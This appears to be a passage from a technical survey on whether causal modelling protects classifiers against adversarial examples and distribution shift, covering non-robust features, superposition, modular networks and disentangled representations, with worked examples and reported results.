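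Much of this protection comes from giving no label when no rendering matches the image exactly. An attacker who changes one pixel slightly can't cause a wrong label but can still prevent the correct one, which counts as a failure in robust accuracy. A usable version would accept the closest rendering instead. Suppose an attacker can move an image by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, and renderings of different classes are always at least $D$ apart. The attacked image is within $\varepsilon$ of its correct rendering and at least $D - \varepsilon$ from any rendering of another class, so the closest match is correct whenever $D > 2\varepsilon$. The protection now depends on how far apart the classes are, as well as on having the right causal model.

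Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit imperfections in the renderer, and they call exhaustive search inefficient. For a scene with ten properties that can each take a hundred values, such a search would require $10^{20}$ renderings.

Schölkopf and colleagues made a weaker claim in 2021 about the opposite causal direction, in which the image causes the label. If a predictor approximates the labelling mechanism, they expect adversarial examples to be harder to find, but they don't say how much harder.

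### Learning from mislabelled images

Whether attacks change non-causal features is partly an empirical question. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation:

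$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[y\, f(x)] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Useful features that fail the second condition are non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether attacks exploit them. They took each training image in CIFAR-10, picked a target class at random, and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image as that class, so a picture of a dog perturbed towards "ship" became a training example of a ship. Nearly all the new labels look wrong to a person, but a new classifier trained only on these images got 63.3% of normal test images right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

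A stricter version assigned every image of a class to the same wrong class, so that all dogs might be labelled as ships. A model that learned from the visible shapes would call every dog in the test set a ship. The new classifier still reached 43.7% accuracy. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy was 87.9% with the first version and 64.4% with the stricter one. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify ordinary images.

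### What the replies changed

Some of the accuracy comes from visible features, which is less surprising. Suppose a visible feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the label, but a perturbation towards "cat" can raise it slightly in every image relabelled "cat", and a network can learn from that small difference. Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such differences account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random version. The strict version controls for this because its visible features strongly indicate the wrong class.

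Wallace showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) that the perturbations aren't necessary. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, had it label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong. A second network trained on those unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% on the normal test set. He concluded that the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues answer in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the leaked information consists of useful features, since a second network couldn't classify new images with useless ones. They suggest that the first network might label green pictures "frog", and the second would then learn to associate green with frogs.

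Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found attacks that don't rely on useful features. His method pushes an image towards the target class for one network while ten similar networks still classify it correctly. These attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on the network they were built for but only 0.8% of the time on a newly trained one. For a standard attack, the rates were 99.6% and 52.1%. When he repeated the strict relabelling experiment with his own perturbations, the new classifier got 2.5% of normal test images right, compared with 23.7% for standard perturbations. It had mostly learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels.

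Engstrom and colleagues accept this result. They had claimed only that useful features are one source of vulnerability, and a footnote in the original paper says the same. The 2026 paper *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* also separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which the 2019 theory doesn't address.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful non-robust features are. They built CIFAR-10 training sets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, trained networks on them in four ways, and divided each network's accuracy by that of a network trained the same way on the original images. The worst ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Non-robust features worked well only with the one method that used labels during the main training,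 so Li and colleagues call them shortcuts tied to one way of training. This makes them less like general-purpose descriptions of an image, but they still predict labels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, say that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted, and propose that interference between features that share neurons is a major cause. Researchers still study non-robust features, however. Judging by its title, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim that such features are useful to medicine.

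### Non-robust features need not be spurious

According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), the prevailing view treats non-robust features as "spurious shortcuts". This conflates how easily a small perturbation can reverse a feature with how reliably the feature predicts labels in other data. Grass behind a cow is a spurious feature, but changing each pixel by 8 brightness steps can't turn a pasture into a beach. By contrast, the fine texture of the cow's coat might be easy to disturb but present in any setting.

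The relabelling experiment shows that non-robust features predict labels on new images from the same distribution, so they aren't chance patterns in the training sample. It doesn't show whether they would still predict labels after a distribution shift. Some might not, as the green frog pictures suggest, but the definition of a non-robust feature doesn't imply that it will stop doing so.

Whether such features cause the label depends on where the label came from, as with the handwritten digits. If annotators labelled the finished images, a pattern too faint for them to see had no influence on the label, and a model that uses only causes of the label should ignore it. In this case the argument's first premise is plausible. But if the label records which animal was photographed, that animal produced both the faint pattern and the visible outline, so a generative classifier would be right to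 use both.

If vulnerability came from spurious features, adversarial training should make models rely on them less. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that it can do the opposite. They studied linear regression with separate core and spurious features, and adversarial training against $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks increased reliance on the spurious ones. ($\ell_1$ attacks limit the sum of the absolute changes, and $\ell_2$ attacks limit their Euclidean length.)

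Using a spurious feature can make a linear model more robust to an $\ell_2$ attack. An attack of size $\varepsilon$ moves the model's score by $\varepsilon$ times the length of the weight vector. If the model uses only a core feature, with weight 1, the score moves by $\varepsilon$. If it splits the weight evenly between the core feature and an equally informative spurious one, the length falls to $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$, so the score moves by only about $0.71\varepsilon$. Splitting doesn't help against an $\ell_\infty$ attack, whose effect depends on the sum of the absolute weights, unless the spurious feature has a larger scale and needs a smaller weight. Moayeri and colleagues found the same exception. They also found that spurious correlations can improve adversarial robustness if they persist in the test data, and they call the view that vulnerability is rooted in spurious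 correlations incomplete.

### The encoder can be attacked

A model can ignore non-causal features only if it can tell which features are causal, and pixels don't come sorted that way. Suppose that the causal predictor of the river's height has to read rainfall from a radar image $x$. Its prediction is

$$\hat{y} = h(e(x))$$

where the encoder $e$ turns the image into an amount of rain and $h$ is the correct causal equation. If an attacker alters the image so that the encoder outputs 30 millimetres instead of 3, the correct equation returns the wrong height.

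Kilbertus and colleagues discuss an attack by Kos, Fischer and Song on a variational autoencoder. This kind of model has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that generates an image from the code. It was the only attack they knew of on a model that seemed to run in the causal direction. They attribute its success to the encoder, which has to infer causes from effects, and see no reason to expect encoders to generalise as well as decoders. This explanation is consistent with their claim about causal mechanisms, but image classifiers are still vulnerable because any practical one needs something like an encoder. Even their search procedure would need a network to suggest which causes to try first, and an attacker could mislead that network.

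Better training may not remove the problem. Kilbertus and colleagues explain that the inverse of a well-behaved function can be unstable, so a tiny change in an effect implies a large change in the inferred cause. If a cause raises the brightness of an image by 0.01 per unit, an encoder that recovers the cause from brightness has to multiply by 100. A change of 0.02 in brightness then moves the estimate by 2 units, even though the encoder has learned the inverse exactly.

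If a network has learned the causal equation from data, attacks may also exploit errors in what it learned, as Schölkopf and colleagues concede in a footnote. An experiment by Nakkiran shows how large this effect can be. He generated images that were almost entirely black (pixel values near −1) or white (near +1), with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule can classify these images correctly even when every pixel changes by up to 0.9. He then trained a standard image network on 10,000 examples until it reproduced 99.9% of their labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data and became fragile as it fitted the wrong labels.

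### Ten thousand true causes

Schölkopf and colleagues observe that the steep gradients attackers exploit may be a defect of the approximation or a property of the function itself. The second possibility arises easily when an outcome has many small causes. Suppose 10,000 independent inputs, each with variance 1, determine a score:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} 0.01\, x_i$$

The label is positive if $s > 0$ and negative otherwise. Every input is a direct cause of the label, there are no spurious features, and the model knows the equation exactly, so its clean accuracy is 100%. The score has a standard deviation of

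$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01^2} = 1$$

Now an attacker moves every input by 0.02, a fiftieth of its standard deviation, in whichever direction hurts. The score moves by

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 2$$

About 95% of scores lie between -2 and 2, so the attack flips about 95% of the answers and robust accuracy is about 5%. If each input moved up or down by 0.02 at random, the score would typically move by 0.02. The attack moves it by 2, a hundred times as far, because all the small changes push the score in the same direction.

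An attack of a given size flips more answers when there are more causes. With $d$ inputs of weight $1/\sqrt{d}$, the score keeps its standard deviation of 1, but moving every input by $\varepsilon$ shifts it by $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. With 100 inputs, the same attack moves the score by 0.2 and flips about 16% of the answers. The shift can be much larger for images, which have thousands of pixels or more.

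The model would resist this attack better if it ignored nearly all of the causes. If it used only 100 of the 10,000 inputs, its robust accuracy would be about 45%, but its clean accuracy would be only 53%, barely better than guessing. The worst-case theorem, by contrast, requires a predictor to use all the direct causes. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarial training has a related effect on networks that learn to reproduce their own inputs. It makes them drop the features that attacks disturb most, even though each input determines one of the correct outputs.

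### What an attack changes

If the equation is true, changing the causes should also change the outcome, but an attacker can instead change the recorded values after the causes have been measured. Suppose a model uses the activity levels of 10,000 genes to predict whether a patient will develop a disease. Changing those levels in the patient's body changes the risk, and the model predicts the new outcome correctly. But if an attacker edits the data file afterwards, only the prediction changes.

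The worst-case theorem covers interventions on measured variables that leave the relationship between the causes and the target intact. Editing the file breaks that relationship, because most of the recorded values now go with the opposite label. Similarly, an attacker alters an image's pixels after the animal, the light and the camera have produced it, so the true label stays the same while the evidence for it changes.

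Schölkopf and colleagues note that adversarial training also minimises a worst-case loss, but over a set of attacks rather than natural interventions. The theorem would still help against an attacker who could edit only the gauge reading. But an attacker can edit every pixel of an image, including those the encoder uses to infer the causes, and tailors each edit to the particular model.

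## Experiments on modular networks

A modular network is a neural network whose parts exchange little information, so that training can change one part without changing the others. If the causal argument is right, such a network should handle distribution shift better when each part models one mechanism. Experimenters can test this directly with synthetic data, because they write the mechanisms themselves and know which ones they have changed.

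### Does the correct causal direction adapt faster?

One supposed benefit of causal structure is that a shift leaves few parts to retrain. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) predicted that a causal model would therefore adapt faster. Their example is rain, which causes people to open umbrellas. A causal model stores $P(\text{rain})$ and $P(\text{umbrella} \mid \text{rain})$, and an anti-causal model stores $P(\text{umbrella})$ and $P(\text{rain} \mid \text{umbrella})$. If rain becomes more common, only $P(\text{rain})$ has to be updated in the causal model, but both parts of the anti-causal model do.

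Bengio and colleagues trained the causal and anti-causal models on plentiful data, changed the distribution of the cause, and updated both on new examples with the same optimiser and learning rate. If each variable has $N$ possible values, the change leaves $N-1$ outdated parameters in the causal model and $N^2-1$ in the anti-causal model, or 9 and 99 for $N = 10$. Over 10,000 runs, the causal model typically adapted faster. Its lead was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples, and the two models eventually fitted the new data equally well. Bengio and colleagues wanted to use this difference in speed to discover which variable is the cause. They expected the causal model to have a smaller advantage if the shift changed $P(\text{effect} \mid \text{cause})$ instead.

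Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found that in this case the causal model can be the slower one. They point out that guarantees for stochastic gradient descent don't usually depend on how many parameters need updating. What matters is how far the parameters have to travel. After $T$ steps with one new example each, the expected error (averaging the parameters over the steps) is at most

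$$\frac{\lVert\theta^{(0)} - \theta^{*}\rVert^2 / c + cB^2}{2\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\theta^{(0)}$ is the starting point, $\theta^{*}$ the nearest optimum after the shift, $c$ sets the learning rate, and $B$ is a constant that is the same for both models.

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and people carry umbrellas on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. The table gives each model's squared distance to its new optimum, measured in log-odds, after two shifts.

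| Shift | Causal model | Anti-causal model |
|---|---|---|
| It now rains on 90% of days | 4.8 | 10.7 |
| People now carry umbrellas on 90% of days, whatever the weather | 13.5 | 8.7 |

In the second row, the causal model has to move two probabilities to 90%, one for rainy days and one for dry days. The anti-causal model only has to move one, $P(\text{umbrella})$. It must also unlearn the link between umbrellas and rain, but the size of that adjustment doesn't depend on how common umbrellas have become. With $K$ values per variable, the causal model has to make the same move $K$ times, so an extreme shift in the effect favours the anti-causal model. Counting parameters would wrongly suggest a small lead for the causal model, since with ten values it has 90 outdated parameters and the anti-causal model has 99.

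Le Priol and colleagues prove that a shift in the cause always favours the causal model, whose squared distance is at least $K$ times smaller than the anti-causal model's. In their simulations with 20 values, the causal model adapted faster after shifts in the cause, and the anti-causal model adapted faster after shifts in the effect. The causal model's advantage was larger, so it was faster on average when both kinds of shift were equally common. With a sparser set of original distributions, or with normally distributed variables, the causal model had only a slight advantage after shifts in the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after shifts in the effect.

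### Causal inputs with little and plentiful data

In *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) moved from two variables to networks of 10 or 20. They generated discrete data from random causal graphs, set one variable to random values, and tested how well each model predicted every variable from the others. The training data did not include these particular interventions.

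All six models had the same architecture, a separate small network for each variable with one hidden layer of 64 neurons. They differed in which inputs those networks could use and in how they were trained:

- Two "monolithic" models used all the other variables. One had ordinary training, and the other had meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly.
- One model used only each variable's direct causes.
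- One used only its direct effects.
- One used both direct causes and direct effects.
- One had to learn the causal graph from data that included interventions.

The experiment mainly tests the choice of inputs rather than the separation into modules, because even the monolithic models had a separate network for each variable. Scherrer and colleagues gave all the models the same number of parameters for making predictions and chose the best learning rate for each.

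With only 100 training examples, the causal models assigned a higher probability to the correct values than the monolithic ones. The gap was larger when the graph had more variables or fewer connections. The model that used only direct effects as inputs did worse than the one that used only direct causes, but the model that used both had the best average score in most settings. Like the river gauge, an effect is a useful clue as long as nobody intervenes on it.

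The causal models' average advantage over the monolithic models did not last. At 1,000 examples, on sparse graphs with 20 variables, the monolithic models were slightly ahead, partly because the causal models had no inputs for variables without causes or for the variable that the experimenters had set.

The causal models kept a clear advantage on one task, predicting the direct causes of the variable that the experimenters had set. Once that variable is set at random, it no longer carries any information about its causes, so models that rely on it can fail badly. More data from the old distribution wouldn't fix this, because it would only estimate more precisely a relationship that the intervention has removed.

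Scherrer and colleagues then retrained the models on a few examples from the new distribution. The monolithic models overfitted when they had ten or fewer examples, sometimes after a single update. All the structured models adapted much faster, but the causal ones were only slightly faster than the rest. Much of the speedup therefore seems to come from having few inputs, whether or not those inputs are causes. The causal models' updates were concentrated in the module for the altered variable, as the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis predicts.

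These models received the causal variables directly, and no hidden variable influenced two of them at once. The model that learned its own graph matched the one given the true graph only when it had enough data, so in practice some of the advantage with small data sets would disappear.

### Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

Usually nobody can give a network its causal variables. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, designed a network that has to discover its own division of labour while it reads a sequence. It consists of several modules, each with its own parameters and its own memory. At each time step:

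1. Each module compares its memory with the current input and divides its attention between that input and a blank.
2. The modules that give the blank the least attention become active, up to a fixed number.
3. Each active module reads the input and updates its memory. The inactive modules keep theirs unchanged.
4. The active modules read from the memories of all the modules, including inactive ones, and add the result to their own.

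The competition in step 2 is meant to make modules specialise, and keeping most information inside each module should stop a change in one process from disrupting the others.

Goyal and colleagues first tested this on a copying task, in which the network reads a short sequence of characters, waits through a series of blank inputs, and then reproduces the characters. They trained the networks with 50 blanks and tested them with 200. The modular network still had a cross-entropy error of 0.00, compared with 3.56 for an LSTM (a standard recurrent network) with the same total memory size and 0.54 for a transformer.

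In a second task, the networks read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time. Goyal and colleagues trained them on 14×14-pixel images and tested them on larger ones, which have longer stretches of empty pixels. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three trials.

| Model | 16×16 | 19×19 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, 4 of 6 modules active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| Modular, 5 of 6 active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
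| Modular, all 6 active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| LSTM, same memory size | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

The comparison with the transformer is the most informative. The transformer was slightly more accurate than the modular network on 16×16 images but 22 points less accurate on 19×19 images, so the modular network's advantage under the larger shift doesn't simply reflect better overall performance. But the advantage depended on the number of active modules. At 19×19, the modular network did worse than the LSTM with five modules active and only slightly better with all six active, which removes the competition between modules.

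The modular network also predicted the motion of bouncing balls better than an LSTM when the number of balls changed between training and testing. Doubling the LSTM's size barely narrowed the difference. Goyal and colleagues say they weren't trying to beat highly optimised alternatives.

On the copying task, different modules were active during the blank stretch and during the characters, which is some evidence of specialisation. It doesn't establish that each module had learned one mechanism, or that this match between modules and mechanisms caused the gains. Modules might help for other reasons, such as making the network easier to train.

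### When modules fail to specialise

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, separated these explanations by building a network in which every module is guaranteed to match one mechanism. Their simplest task uses two random inputs and a set of rules. For each example, a context variable $c$ picks one rule, and the rule determines how to combine the inputs:

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

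They gave each modular network as many modules as there were rules. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the modules' outputs, $\hat y = \sum_m p_m \hat y_m$, and the models differ in what sets the weights $p_m$:

| Model | How it combines modules |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | One large network with no modules |
| Modular | Learns weights from the inputs and the context |
| Context-only | Learns weights from the context alone |
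| Perfectly specialised | The experimenters assign one module to each rule |

All four models received both the inputs and the context. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks on tasks with 2 to 32 rules, using three architectures, five model sizes and an unlimited supply of new examples. They then tested the networks on ordinary data and under distribution shift. The shifted data had inputs with a larger variance or, for the architectures that read sequences, a different sequence length.

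The perfectly specialised networks did best in most comparisons, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. Their advantage was largest when there were many rules. With only a few rules, the monolithic networks often did about as well and sometimes better. The ordinary modular networks usually beat the monolithic ones, but often only slightly.

The ordinary modular networks did not learn to specialise properly. In one example, one module was never active while another handled two rules. Such failures became more common as the number of rules grew, which is when specialisation would have helped most. Context-only networks did somewhat better but had the same problem. The ordinary modular networks could represent the perfectly specialised solution, so the problem was in how they were trained. Mittal and colleagues suggest that load balancing, which encourages a network to use all its modules,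 might help.

The results support the idea that modules should match mechanisms, but they also show that having modules doesn't ensure a match. The perfectly specialised network needed a correct label for the rule behind every example, and real data rarely include such labels. The shifts in these tests changed the inputs but left every rule intact, so the experiment doesn't test whether a specialised network can relearn one altered rule without disturbing the others.

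### An attacker can target the gate

None of these experiments included an adversarial attack. Mittal and colleagues' modular networks are a form of mixture of experts, in which a gate sets how much each module, or expert, contributes to an answer. The experts don't necessarily correspond to causes. Even if they do, an attacker can also target the gate.

Suppose one expert computes $x_1 + x_2$, another computes $x_1 - x_2$, and the label is the sign of whichever result applies. For the inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, the experts return 4 and −2. If the first rule applies and an attacker can change each input by at most 0.1, the correct expert still returns at least 3.8. If the gate reads only a context variable that the attacker hasn't altered, it keeps choosing that expert and the attack fails. But if the gate also reads the inputs, and the change makes it choose the other expert, the answer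 becomes negative even though both experts applied their rules correctly.

The mixture's sensitivity to its inputs has two parts:

$$\nabla_x \hat y = \sum_m p_m \nabla_x \hat y_m + \sum_m \hat y_m \nabla_x p_m$$

The first sum is a weighted average of the experts' sensitivities, so it can't be larger than that of the most sensitive expert. The second comes from the gate. It vanishes if all the experts give the same answer and can be large if they disagree. Specialised experts disagree more often, so the specialisation that helped under distribution shift also makes a wrong choice by the gate more harmful. A gate that selects only the top few modules, as in Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, can abruptly switch modules after a tiny change in the input.

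A mixture of experts isn't necessarily easier to attack than an ordinary network, since its experts might be less sensitive or its gate might be very stable. Mittal and colleagues' results don't show how easily an attacker could switch a trained gate. They suggest that a gate should depend only on the information that identifies the mechanism, because the context-only networks also specialised slightly better than the ordinary modular ones.

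### Superposition

Another possible source of vulnerability is the way a network stores its features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activations and letting those directions overlap. This is called superposition. It works well when few features are active at once, but each active feature slightly changes the network's reading of the others. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $\mathbf{v}_i$, of length 1, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

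$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j^\top \mathbf{v}_i)$$

and the sum is the interference. Suppose that a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.05 each. If three of them are active at strength 1 in an ordinary image, they add at most 0.15 to the reading. An attacker who changes all 100 by just 0.1, each in the harmful direction, adds 0.5.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind on toy networks in 2022. Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with a stronger attack. Their networks had to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. When the features were active less often, the networks used more superposition and became more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability when they arranged features in opposite pairs. Changing how often features are active also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have hidden part of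 the effect rather than created it.

Gorton and Lewis also found that adversarial training, which made the toy networks more robust, reduced their superposition. In one comparison, the average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. The amount of superposition didn't fully determine vulnerability, since adversarially trained networks were often more robust than ordinary ones with the same amount. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features also matters.

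Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks designed to separate overlapping features, on the classifier's internal activations. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained classifiers more accurately, as one would expect if those classifiers used less superposition. Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in such a classifier, so the experiment couldn't test whether reducing it would make the classifier more robust.

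Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted adversarial attacks in a synthetic task. Each input is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network must pass this information through fewer neurons than there are classes. The researchers used the overlaps between the class directions to calculate the most damaging small change to the inputs, then compared it with the change a standard attack found.

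| Classes | Neurons | Similarity of predicted and actual attack |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 |

A similarity of 1 would mean identical directions, and random changes scored about 0. The success rate of attacks built for one network and used on another rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' feature arrangements became more alike.

Every input in this task is a cause of the label, and the networks were more than 95% accurate on unaltered data. Stevinson and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the correct label stayed the same, so the vulnerability can't come from spurious features. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. They also found attacks with the predicted structure on image classifiers they built with a similar bottleneck.

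Whether modules solve this problem by keeping features apart depends on how many neurons each feature has. Suppose that 100 features share 20 neurons and overlap as evenly as possible. For each feature, the squared overlaps with all the others then add up to $100/20 - 1 = 4$. If we divide the network into five modules, each with 20 features and 4 neurons, the sum is still $20/4 - 1 = 4$, because features within a module interfere more, which offsets the lack of interference between modules. An attacker who can change the feature strengths by a total Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon$ can still shift any one reading by $2\varepsilon$ through interference.

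The division does help against an attacker who can change every feature by $\varepsilon$. The largest possible shift from interference falls from about $20\varepsilon$ to about $9\varepsilon$, because only 19 other features can now interfere with each one, instead of 99. To protect against both attackers, the network would need more neurons per feature or would have to represent fewer features.

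## Experiments on disentangled and object-based representations

In several of the experiments on modular networks, the network received the causal variables as inputs. A model given only pixels first needs an encoder to extract those variables. Researchers often want the encoder to produce a disentangled representation, in which separate components stand for separate factors, such as an object's colour and its position. A classifier could then use the components it needs and ignore the rest. Some classifiers designed to resist attacks rely on the same idea to separate causal from nuisance signals.

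### Learning and scoring disentangled codes

Researchers usually test disentanglement on images whose factors they control. The dSprites data set, for example, has 737,280 black-and-white images, one for every combination of shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position.

Most methods adapt the variational autoencoder. For an image $x$ and its code $z$, the β-VAE chooses its encoder $q$ and decoder $p$ to maximise

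$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises codes that depart from a distribution $p(z)$ with independent components, and a larger $\beta$ makes this penalty stronger.

Researchers need to know the true factors to score how well a code is disentangled. For the DCI disentanglement score, they train a model to predict each factor from the code and record how much each component contributes. A component gets the highest score if it helps predict only one factor. The mutual information gap instead measures how much more information about each factor the most informative component contains than the second most informative one.

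Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled images alone can't determine the right code. Suppose each image shows a dot whose position $h$ and brightness $b$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

$$u = \frac{h+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{h-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

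The variables $u$ and $v$ are also independent and normal with variance 1, and a decoder can draw exactly the same images from them as from $h$ and $b$. The images therefore provide no basis for choosing between the two codes, even though moving the dot changes both $u$ and $v$. The theorem extends this result to any independent factors with a density. Learning the right code therefore requires labels or built-in assumptions that happen to suit the data.

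Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Models with higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably need fewer labelled examples to learn a new task. They advise caution about this result, because their models didn't reliably produce disentangled codes.

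A little supervision can remove the ambiguity. If a model sees pairs of images that differ only in the position of the dot, only one component of the right code changes within each pair, whereas both $u$ and $v$ change in the mixed code. Researchers call this weak supervision because nobody has to label the factors.

### Unseen combinations of factors

A model that has learned separate factors should be able to recombine them. *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) tested this by leaving combinations out of the training data. According to *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), highly disentangled autoencoders succeeded in these tests when only one combination of all the factors was missing. They failed when a combination of just some of the factors was missing entirely, such as squares on the right-hand side at any size or rotation.

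Montero and colleagues got the same result when they fed perfectly disentangled codes straight into the model. The decoder had the correct factors and still couldn't draw them in a new combination, so better disentanglement could not have fixed this failure.

Similar failures occur when a model classifies images instead of generating them. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) trained classifiers to read shape and size from learned codes. Accuracy was often no better than guessing on new combinations of familiar shapes and sizes, although every model did well on a randomly chosen test set. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) still calls the link between disentanglement and this kind of generalisation an open debate. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) identifies interacting factors as the hard case, which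 existing approaches are known to struggle with.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) made the widest comparison in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. They trained more than 2,000 models of 17 kinds to predict the factors behind an image, then tested them on new combinations of familiar factor values, values between those in the training data (interpolation) and values beyond them (extrapolation). The table gives results on real photographs of objects attached to a robotic finger. The score is $R^2$ in per cent, where 100 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and negative scores are worse.

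| Model | Random test images | New combinations | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, unsupervised | 79.4 | −6.2 | 10.9 | −9.9 |
| PCL, weakly supervised | 95.8 | 10.7 | 21.8 | −4.1 |
| Small convolutional network | 99.8 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 100.0 | 26.3 | 29.4 | 22.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 100.0 | 26.1 | 23.3 | 20.7 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 99.8 | 23.8 | 43.6 | 54.1 |
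| ResNet-101, pretrained | 99.8 | 37.0 | 35.4 | 41.6 |

The first two models are designed to produce disentangled codes, and a small network then learns to predict the factors from those codes. The other five learn to predict the factors directly. All but one of the ordinary networks did better on new combinations than any of the four disentanglement methods. But the ordinary networks also used labels to train their encoders, so this comparison can't separate the effect of disentanglement from the effect of supervision.

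The two ResNets that started from random weights performed similarly despite their different sizes. Pretraining on ImageNet photographs roughly doubled both networks' extrapolation scores but had no consistent effect on their scores for new combinations.

Among the disentanglement methods, higher DCI scores were associated with better predictions (a correlation of 0.63). Disentanglement might explain this, but Locatello and colleagues warn that some disentanglement scores may also reflect how much information a code contains, whether or not the code separates it.

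The disentangled models did better on dSprites. One of them, SlowVAE, had the highest extrapolation score (66.7), although it was less accurate than a ResNet-50 on random test images. SlowVAE's lead disappeared when Schott and colleagues removed rotations that leave a shape looking the same, such as turning a square by 90 degrees. The small convolutional network then scored 78.4 and SlowVAE 77.1.

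To find the source of the errors, they also trained the small prediction network on the true factors instead of a learned code. It scored above 99 in every test. The task was easy, since the network only had to copy its inputs or reverse their signs, but the result suggests that the disentangled models failed because their encoders didn't recover the factors from unfamiliar images.

When one factor took an unseen value, the models tended to predict a value for it closer to the training average, but they still predicted the other factors fairly accurately. Confining errors to one factor is an expected benefit of causal structure, and ordinary networks showed it here too.

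### Transfer to a real robot

If encoders are the weak point, disentanglement should help more when the encoder has already seen images like those in the test. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* with a million simulated images of a robot finger next to a cube. The images vary in seven factors, including three joint angles and the cube's position and colour. They trained 1,080 β-VAEs, half of them on pairs of images that differed in one factor. Of these weakly supervised models, 29% had a DCI score above 99%.

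They then trained predictors to read every factor except colour from each code, and tested them under three kinds of shift:

| What is new in the test | Link between disentanglement and accuracy |
|---|---|
| The predictor has not seen these cube colours, but the encoder has | Strong for decision trees, mild for neural networks |
| Neither the predictor nor the encoder has seen these cube colours | Weaker, but still noticeable for decision trees |
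| Real photographs of the robot | Minor at best |

Decision trees gain more from disentanglement because each split uses one component of the code, whereas a neural network can learn to unmix the components. So disentanglement was most useful to a simple predictor with a familiar encoder.

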